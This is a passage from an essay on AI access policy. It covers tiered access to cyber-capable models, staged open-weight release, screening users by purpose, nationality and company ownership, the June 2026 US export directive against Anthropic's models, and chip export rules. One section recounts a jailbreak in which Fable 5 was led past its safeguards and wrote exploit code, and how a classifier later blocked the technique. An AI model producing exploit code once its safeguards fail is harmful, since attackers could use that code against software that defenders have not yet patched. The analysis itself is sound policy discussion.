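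The participants found 129,000 flaws in four months, or about 32,000 a month. If they could repair 20,000 a month, they would end July with 49,000 known flaws still open, and the backlog would grow by 12,000 a month as long as they kept finding flaws at the same rate. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular had warned of "a giant backlog full of good intentions" in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). The count exaggerates the danger somewhat, because many flaws are minor. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. A company can make good use of a short head start by repairing the serious flaws first.

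Cloudflare can also install a repair on its own servers. A company that sells software has to write and test the repair, then wait for customers to test and install it. Their caution is reasonable, because a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Hospitals and utilities have the hardest time, since their systems run all day and every interruption does some harm. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that finding flaws faster can even help attackers if the organisations that run the software cannot keep up. A published repair shows a skilled attacker where the flaw was, so any hospital that has not installed it becomes easier to attack.

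A cloud company can therefore fix its worst flaws in four months, but a hospital often needs longer to install other companies' repairs. The third premise of the argument holds for the organisations that Anthropic admitted first but is doubtful for many of those that depend on them. Ee and Kraprayoon conclude that organisations with access also need tools that suit their equipment, such as a water company's, and engineers who can install them, and that governments should pay for both. They compare restriction to a pandemic lockdown, which allows time to develop a vaccine but does not produce one.

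Each head start is short, but new models bring new ones. Anthropic, for example, followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A defender who gets every model six months late is always six months behind the admitted organisations. A developer that defends each restriction as temporary should check who has had to wait every time.

### Releasing open weights in stages

Publishing a model's weights gives defenders and attackers the same access at the same time. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness instead. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to people's health and genetic data. Other researchers could experiment in a *sandbox*, a controlled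 environment where they can use the model without holding its weights.

The comparison with health data is weaker than it looks, because a biobank leak harms the people whose records it contains, while a leaked model, such as LLaMA, gives every recipient a working tool. If a thousand scientists are allowed to download a model, a single careless one could leak it. The sandbox avoids this problem but gives up most of the benefits of open weights.

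A tier also does little if a competitor ignores it. Özcan and colleagues cite Anthropic's closed model Opus 4, which the company flagged as potentially helpful for making weapons of mass destruction, and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download and which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no common standard for comparing them. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop one. They accept that checking credentials and running sandboxes would cost developers money, and that some future models might be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

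Staged release is most convincing as a delay. A developer could give software maintainers access to a model four months before publishing its weights, if that is enough time to finish the important repairs. If no repair can protect against a capability, waiting would only postpone the harm.

### Whether a developer can know the purpose

Critics can object that nobody can observe a purpose, and that a person who is honest today may take a bribe next year. Developers therefore rely on proxies such as identity, employer and past work, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants would admit 9,405 honest people and 10 criminals, but about 85% of the people it refused would be honest (495 of 585). A refusal would therefore be poor evidence that someone was dangerous,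 and a developer should not hold it against the applicant elsewhere.

The ten criminals matter more if the model is very capable. But a developer that hosts the model can keep checking users after admitting them. It can ask for proof that the user controls the system under test, look for patterns that suggest an attack, and close the account. A moderately accurate initial check is therefore acceptable for capabilities whose misuse takes time and leaves traces. It is not good enough where one session could do irreparable damage. In those cases, the developer has reason to run the test itself and hand over only the results.

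Honest users also create a risk, since anyone who wants the model can try to steal it from them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that a short list of privileged defenders is a high-value target. Requiring good security of applicants is therefore justified even when their purpose is beyond doubt. Monitoring also has a drawback for honest users, because a company's questions to the model can reveal exactly where the company's defences are weak, and it may not want a developer to keep a record of them.

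### Who has to wait

Large customers got access first, while hospitals and volunteer maintainers waited. This order was reasonable for the first few months because the large companies' repairs protect everyone who uses their products, as in the example of the cloud company. That reason weakens as the large companies fix their worst flaws, because another month of access then prevents less harm at Microsoft and might prevent more at a hospital that writes some of its own software. It also doesn't apply to old equipment whose maker has gone out of business.

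Access alone would not help many of those who waited. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, and a hospital may have no one to act on the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the company has put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs, and has started a $35 million fund for open-source software. SecurityWeek reports that the fund is starting with a few larger grants. That is a sensible way to test the fund, but the money may take a long time to reach someone who maintains a small but widely used program in the evenings and now receives a stream of flaw reports from other people's models.

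Defenders outside the United States have a similar complaint. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that the first Glasswing group consisted largely of big American companies. The June expansion added organisations in India, Japan, Germany and other countries, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a small number in India got in. The US suspension later that month showed how quickly a foreign partner could lose the model. An Indian bank benefits when Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, but that doesn't protect the payment software the bank wrote itself. If access depends on need, the developer has to count that exposure in full, wherever the bank's customers live.

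Admission also helps companies compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had it from the start. A smaller rival that met the same security requirements but was not admitted would lose customers to them for a reason unrelated to the quality of its work. OpenAI's ban on passing Daybreak access to customers limits this advantage, but an approved company may still use what it learns to improve its own products.

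The advantage is an acceptable side effect if protecting the public requires it. That is plausible for the maker of an operating system but less so for one of several competing security vendors. A developer can reduce the advantage by publishing its requirements and admitting every vendor that meets them on the same date. It should also question its own motives, since selective access lets it profit from a model it considers too dangerous to sell openly. Some critics conclude that companies should not make these choices at all.

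### A researcher with no employer

Imagine a security researcher who works alone in a poor country. She has found thirty serious flaws in mobile payment software and reported each one privately to its maker. Millions of people keep their savings in accounts that depend on this software, and nobody pays anyone else to check it. She wants to protect these people, and her record is good evidence of that. Without her, the flaws may stay open until a thief finds them.

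Anthropic would let her apply for its Defense tier but nothing higher. OpenAI does not take individual applications for Red, though it has made some exceptions, so she could hope for Blue, which would give her fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and the ordinary public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says she would need a paid plan, a physical security key that meets a certain standard, and a successful identity check. If she failed the check, support staff could not overrule the decision or explain it. Daybreak is also not available in every region.

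The security key is a fair requirement because it makes her account much harder to steal and she can meet it by buying one. If she can't afford a key or have one delivered, OpenAI could send her one. Requiring a paid plan mainly tests whether she can pay, which has little to do with whether she is honest or what she would protect. A developer that already gives grants could waive that requirement.

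Her lack of an employer is a harder problem. An employer could supervise her, keep its own records and answer for what she does, so employment is some evidence of trustworthiness, though imperfect, because a careless company may supervise nobody. Other arrangements could provide much of the same assurance. A bug bounty platform or a national computer emergency team could vouch for her, or the developer could let her use the model in a sandbox that held only the payment software and was cut off from other networks. Setting this up would take staff time, and for a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could reasonably keep her out of Red until it had done so. Never trying would be much less reasonable, because it would exclude her from each new model for something she may be unable to change.

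The user may also be refused because of her region. OpenAI attributes regional limits to its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. If it cannot check documents from her country, it could accept other proof of identity. If it would still refuse her after confirming who she is, the reason must be something about the country itself rather than her purpose or need.

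## The nationality and ownership of the user

A developer that refuses the researcher because of her country treats her nationality as evidence of what she might do, or of what her government might make her do. Companies can also lose access because of the country their owners are in. Both can be refused even if they have a good record and an excellent purpose. In June 2026 the US government applied this ground when it required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use Anthropic's two most capable models.

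### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to *jailbreak* Fable 5 (to phrase requests so that the model's safeguards fail to block them). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed an individual licence to transfer either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's foreign employees.

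Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a script he wrote to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering, which happened at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

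Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. A French engineer's access to Mythos 5 now depended on her employer. Anthropic could give her the model without a licence if she worked for a listed bank, but not if she worked for an unlisted one.

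On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions in a third letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

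### The government's account and Anthropic's

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's side from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. He considered the flaw serious enough to make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

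According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found a small number of minor flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

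Both parties had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was losing sales and preparing to list its shares. The administration had been fighting the company since February, when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's account has some outside support. A security researcher who reviewed the findings told the press that Amazon's team had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, cites her assessment.

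Neither side's account of the jailbreak explains a rule about foreigners. If Sacks is right, an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the administration had good reason to want the model fixed or withdrawn for everyone. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese spy could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7. Sobhan also reports a concern that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries might misuse the models. That could justify restricting people who work for those agencies, but it is a poor reason to cut off foreigners who have no connection to them.

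The dispute's resolution also suggests that nationality was not the real issue. None of the reported conditions concerns nationality. Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, regardless of who sends the request, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Export law gives the Commerce Department power over transfers to foreigners, but not over ordinary sales to Americans. The department may have used the power it had to deal with a product it thought unsafe.

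Anthropic had its own complaint about unequal treatment. Foreigners could still use GPT-5.5, which by Anthropic's account could find the same flaws. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the dangerous capability was unique to one developer and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. OpenAI did limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but a request to delay a new model is much milder than an order that takes an existing one away from its users. If GPT-5.5 was equally dangerous, no relevant difference justified treating the two companies so differently.

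### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the order was the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally publishes a rule that names the controlled items and the places that need a licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement privately and immediately, without public comment. BIS has often used such letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

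Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use. The regulations tie the second power to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to restrict citizens of every country.

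His definition of a foreigner made the rule a worse fit for its purpose. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States could therefore have used Fable 5, while a Canadian in Toronto could not. If the aim was to keep the model from Chinese intelligence, the rule excluded the Canadian, over whom China almost certainly had no power, but not the Chinese citizen, over whom it might have some.

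The order used the concept of a *deemed export* to cover foreigners inside the country. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so an American engineer who hands a controlled design to a German colleague in Texas has exported it to Germany. With Fable 5, it is hard to say what the user has received. Export controls assume that an item moves, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the model stays on American servers and only access to its abilities crosses the border.

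Rozenshtein considers whether the government might be controlling the weights, the outputs, or any access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to fit into the law, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

It is less clear whether the regulations cover a model's outputs. They cover information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, so instructions for attack software might qualify, but ordinary outputs such as cooking recipes would not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order named the models and not any particular outputs. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

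Access counts as a deemed export only if it "releases" technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A Fable 5 user gets answers to questions without seeing the weights or the source code.

The government's best reply is that access can reveal a lot through distillation, in which a rival trains a model on enough of the answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive only if distillation is about as hard, and Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories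 distil its models. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so the risk could justify limiting how many a customer may ask, but it is a weak reason to deny access altogether.

Congress had also been considering a bill that would have settled the matter. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill suggests that BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

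A court might have decided the question if the order had lasted longer. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and that the company called the loss of Fable 5 an existential harm. Legion could not rely on the usual review for arbitrariness, so it argued that the department had exceeded its powers. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order.

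BIS has since claimed authority over remote access, at least to chips, which it used to treat as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that restricts renting computing power to certain foreign companies, although the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. Model weights fit export law best, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed them from the control list.

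### The argument for judging people by their passports

A court could have found the order lawful without finding it fair. The case for excluding foreign nationals has four premises:

1. Some foreign states would use an advanced model to do serious harm.
2. Those states can compel or recruit their own citizens more easily than other people.
3. A developer cannot see a user's intentions, or the pressure she is under, but it can see her nationality.
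4. Excluding people by nationality prevents enough harm to justify what they lose, and no less exclusionary rule would work about as well.

The first premise is plausible. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the order's legal basis, accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual support to fears about foreign military intelligence. But the premise supports restrictions only on citizens of the states that raise those fears. Nobody has suggested, for example, that Fable 5 needed protecting from Norwegian or Canadian intelligence services.

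Nationality is a weaker reason to restrict emigrants, because their government usually has less control over them, though it may still threaten their parents. States also recruit other countries' citizens. Aldrich Ames, an American, sold the CIA's secrets to Moscow for years. A rule that excluded every foreigner would give foreign intelligence services even more reason to recruit Americans, because only Americans would have access.

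Nationality is also harder to determine than the third premise implies. People usually sign up for an AI model with an email address. The R Street Institute points out that users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and that nothing in the order stopped an American from sending a foreigner the model's answers. Companies also build models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned readers that a sales platform or coding tool might automatically pass a foreign employee's requests to Fable 5, so readers would have to trace every such connection.

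A developer could verify a user's nationality by asking for her passport. The passport would also establish her identity, so the developer could then check her work, her record and her reasons for wanting the model, as OpenAI does for trusted access. Nationality is most useful when a developer knows nothing else about a user, but a developer that can verify it can usually learn more about her.

### An invented example

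The fourth premise depends on numbers that nobody has published, and the order came with no evidence that foreigners misuse models more often than Americans do. As an invented example, suppose a model has a million foreign users, of whom 100 would misuse it, and a million domestic users, of whom 50 would. Foreign users would be twice as likely as domestic users to misuse the model, but 99.99% of them would not misuse it.

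One rule excludes all foreigners. Another screens everyone, catching 90% of those who would misuse the model and wrongly flagging 1% of those who would not. A third excludes foreigners and screens domestic users.

| Rule | Misusers stopped | Misusers left | Harmless people refused | Harmless people refused per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude foreigners | 100 | 50 | 999,900 | 9,999 |
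| Screen everyone | 135 | 15 | About 20,000 | About 148 |
| Exclude foreigners, screen the rest | 145 | 5 | About 1,009,900 | About 6,965 |

Screening everyone stops more misuse than excluding people by nationality alone, because it also catches Americans who would misuse AI, and it refuses about one-fiftieth as many harmless people.

Exclusion would stop more misusers than the screen if the screen caught fewer than two-thirds of them, but it still might not be the better rule. If the screen caught only half, exclusion would stop 25 more misusers and refuse about 980,000 more harmless people, or roughly 39,000 for each additional misuser. Exclusion would then be justified only if stopping one misuser prevented more harm than 39,000 refusals caused. Exclusion could also stop more misusers than a better screen if misuse were much more common among foreigners. With 50 misusers at home and a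 screen that caught 90%, there would have to be more than 450 misusers among the million foreigners, over nine times the domestic rate.

A defender of exclusion would do better to argue for the third rule, since a government can use both methods. Adding exclusion to the screen stops ten more misusers and refuses about 990,000 more harmless people, or 99,000 for each additional misuser. That might be acceptable if one misuse could kill thousands, but then the five remaining domestic misusers would be intolerable too, and the government should probably withdraw the model from everyone.

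All these figures make exclusion look more effective than it would be, because they are calculated as if it worked perfectly. The people most determined to misuse a model are also the most likely to lie about where they come from. If 60 of the 100 foreign misusers got in through a VPN or an American's account, exclusion would stop only 40 of them, while most of the harmless foreigners would obey the rule and lose access to the model.

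A narrower exclusion is easier to defend. Suppose 80 of the 100 foreign misusers are among 50,000 users from two hostile states. Excluding those 50,000 people and screening everyone else would stop eight more misusers than screening alone, but would also refuse about 49,400 more harmless people. That is about 6,200 for each additional misuser, which a government might reasonably accept to prevent an attack on a power grid. The rule would also be more insulting than the June order, because it singles out two nationalities, and it would wrongly refuse the same people repeatedly. A government that chose it would need real evidence about the two states and a way for individuals to prove that they are harmless.

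The time it takes to build a screen could also justify excluding foreigners. Anthropic had its new classifier ready in under three weeks, and some harm could have happened in the meantime. But excluding foreigners would leave domestic misusers with access to the model. A short suspension for everyone would stop them too, without treating anyone differently by nationality, and in June it was the only step Anthropic could take quickly.

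The harm from excluding foreign users extends beyond those users. Legion's Canadian developers lost a tool they were using to build an American product. According to Sobhan, European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason to build European AI. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a repost from the trade press, relays a European Commission warning that the controls should not discriminate. If foreign customers move to developers that American officials cannot inspect, the exclusion may reduce the government's ability to prevent misuse.

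### Companies controlled from abroad

Anthropic's rule on foreign control is based on a company's ownership, not on the nationality of individual users. Its terms already barred customers in certain regions, including China, but companies based there were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a region where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists the main countries affected, and Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the rule as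 a first for an American AI company.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Companies under the control of authoritarian states may have a legal duty to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and they find it hard to refuse wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A subsidiary could use Claude to build things that end up serving a foreign military. It could also distil Claude to train its parent's models and help the parent compete with companies from the United States and its allies. This last reason differs from the others because an honest Chinese-owned company might still compete, so preventing that competition has to be justified by national advantage rather than the danger of espionage.

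The 50% test is easy to apply when one company owns another directly. Suppose a Chinese carmaker owns 80% of a Swedish one. The Swedish company is excluded even if all its employees are Swedes and it only wants help with its payroll. The test is less clear when ownership is indirect. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software company in Stockholm, multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the software company. But it can outvote the other owners at each step, so in practice it controls both companies. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how to count such indirect stakes, though the announcement's broader wording about control should cover this case.

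The US government has written a similar test. Its Affiliates Rule would extend export restrictions to foreign companies owned at least 50% by organisations on its restricted lists, counting several such owners together. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. An evenly split joint venture would meet the government's percentage test but not Anthropic's. The larger difference is that the government counts only owners it has restricted, usually for something specific to them, while Anthropic counts every company in a region.

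Control of a company is in some ways a better proxy than a person's citizenship. A majority owner can appoint the directors, replace the managers and order the company to hand over data, so a state can put pressure on a subsidiary through its parent. Citizenship gives a state no comparable hold over an emigrant. A company can also change its ownership by selling shares, and regulators often keep records that a developer can check. Excluding a company is also less likely to demean anyone. Anthropic's ownership rule does not stop a Chinese citizen living in Paris from paying for her own account, whereas the June order did.

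In other ways ownership is a worse guide. A spy agency can set up a company in Delaware under an American's name and pass an ownership test. An investor with 30% of the shares may have a veto over a company's decisions, or may control the company if the other shares are spread among many owners. A wholly American company with factories in China may also find it very hard to refuse Chinese officials. And if a Chinese investor bought 51% of a chain of Swedish clinics, the rule would hurt patients who were just as deserving as before.

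Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong where a company has something a foreign state wants, such as personal data, or uses enough of the model to distil it. It is much weaker for the clinics. In its announcement, Anthropic asserts the risk without giving figures for how often subsidiaries have passed things to a government, and it does not mention exceptions. It could allow some by capping the number of requests, which would hinder distillation, or by requiring an independent manager to control the account and keep its data from the parent. Checking that these arrangements worked would cost money, and Anthropic may decide that a small clinic is not worth the trouble, but it would then be refusing the clinic for a commercial reason, whether or not the clinic was dangerous.

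### A foreign researcher inside the developer

A Chinese citizen might work for an American developer in San Francisco, building the classifiers that stop the public from using its models for hacking. Under the June order, she would have lost access if she was on a work visa, but not if she had permanent residence. Receiving a green card would not have changed her loyalties or her family.

A foreign employee of an AI developer is a harder case than an ordinary customer because she may be able to reach the model's weights. A customer who turns out to be a spy can only get answers from the model until the developer closes the account, but an employee could take the whole model. The legal argument for restricting her is also stronger, since direct access to weights probably does count as a release of technology.

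Her employer knows far more about her than about any customer, because it has seen her work for years and can ask her colleagues. This is good evidence that she is honest, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about compulsion, because an honest person may give in if officials threaten her parents. A developer that ignored this risk would be careless with other people's safety.

Excluding her from the model is still a poor response. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a jailbreak, and would make it much harder over time for American developers to recruit from abroad. Lutnick seems to have accepted some of this, since he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, before he let the public back in. The developer can also protect the weights in ways that don't depend on who she is, and that would stop an American colleague who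 had taken a bribe as well. It can prevent any employee from copying the weights alone, record every attempt to access them, and let her test the running model without opening the weights file.

Existing safeguards may sometimes not be enough. If the developer learns that a foreign government is threatening the families of its staff, it could move an employee with close relatives in that country to work that does not involve the weights. It should tell her why, keep her pay the same and set a date to review the decision. It should also ask which other employees have close relatives there. A passport check would miss, for example, an American citizen who has a brother in Shanghai and is open to the same threat.

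## The risk that chips are passed on

Sending AI chips to an honest company in a friendly country can still be risky, because someone there may pass them on to a buyer the law bars from getting them. Export lawyers call this *diversion*. A government can restrict access on this ground without thinking that the company itself would do anything dangerous.

The risk that chips will be passed on differs from the risk posed by a hostile government. The United States keeps advanced chips from Russia because of what Russia might do with them, but it now requires a licence to send them to Singapore because of where they might go afterwards. A country with a smuggling problem can become a safe customer by catching the smugglers, which would not be enough if its government were hostile.

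National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) distinguishes two ways a barred user can get computing power. A smuggler can deliver the chips, or a data centre can rent out access to its chips over the internet.

Four claims must hold before either risk justifies a restriction:

1. The government has good reason to bar the final user.
2. Chips or computing sent to certain recipients often reach that user.
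3. Officials can tell those recipients from safer ones.
4. Restricting them prevents enough harm to justify what honest recipients lose, and no milder rule would work about as well.

The first claim makes this ground depend on another one. If the United States had no good reason to keep a chip from a company in Shanghai, it could hardly justify punishing a company in Kuala Lumpur for passing the chip on. That reason has already weakened for some chips. American officials now consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, sometimes in return for a share of the revenue. Formally, they also consider applications to send the same chip to Singapore case by case.

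### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on the country.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
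| Middle | About 120 countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, plus small orders |
| Bottom | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Normally refused |

The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap for a middle-group country came to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the cap. According to National Law Review, a customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

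Companies could get more chips if BIS approved them as trusted operators. A company based in the top group could get approval for most of the world at once. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in top-group countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in the middle group had to apply country by country, but could work up to about 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. Companies in both groups had to meet security standards. A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the US government.

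Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect ai* summarises the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. But BIS gave two criteria for the top group: members' governments had taken measures against diversion, and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. Only the first criterion was about security conditions, so a country could have strong measures against diversion and still fail the second.

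Countries in the middle group objected at once. BIS had put ten members of the European Union in the top group and left out the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The risk of diversion poorly explains this division, because all EU members apply the same export control regulation and goods cross from Spain to Portugal without customs checks. Portugal might have enforced the regulation less well than Spain, but BIS published no assessment showing this.

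The cap was also crude. India and Malta would have had the same allowance, although India has more than 2,000 times as many people. An Indian university that would never have passed chips on could have been refused them because earlier buyers had used up the quota. A cap limits how many chips can leak even if officials misjudge every buyer, but it does so by turning away safe buyers along with risky ones.

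Most of the rule would have applied from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The announcement came amid protests from industry and American partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement arrived eighteen months later.

### The rule of November 2026

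The replacement has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It separately controls what a data centre does with its chips and where the chips go.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere outside the United States gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing to companies that are based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Haiti and the Central African Republic among the embargoed countries, along with China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security borrowed a list made for weapons, so the rule covers some countries, such as Haiti, where nobody has suggested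 that companies are about to train dangerous models.

The supplier must also obtain the checks that the data centre has made on its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot supply this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The control also covers a client from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company. It still applies after the chips are delivered, so a centre that later takes on a large Chinese client needs permission.

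This is much closer to individual assessment than the Diffusion Rule's caps were. A data centre in Norway that serves Norwegian hospitals can buy as many chips as it likes, provided it can show who its clients are. The presumption against operators that don't answer is also reasonable, since otherwise a smuggler could pass the check by staying silent. It is harsher on an honest operator that cannot trace a client's ownership. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, says that private equity firms and pension funds can make it hard to establish who controls even the data centres themselves.

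The second control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. The only general exemption is for buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. For those buyers, the supplier only has to report each month's shipments to BIS.

The first control also has an exception for *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The distinction is sensible in principle, because a program that suggests products is a smaller security risk than one that writes attack code, but the same chips can run both. The exception therefore works only if somebody checks what the client is running, and a supplier's initial report cannot do that. Katten also points out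 that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts the text of the exception by describing recommender operators as needing a licence after 90 days, so a company that relied on the text could find that BIS disagreed.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The threshold works out at 758 H100s:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

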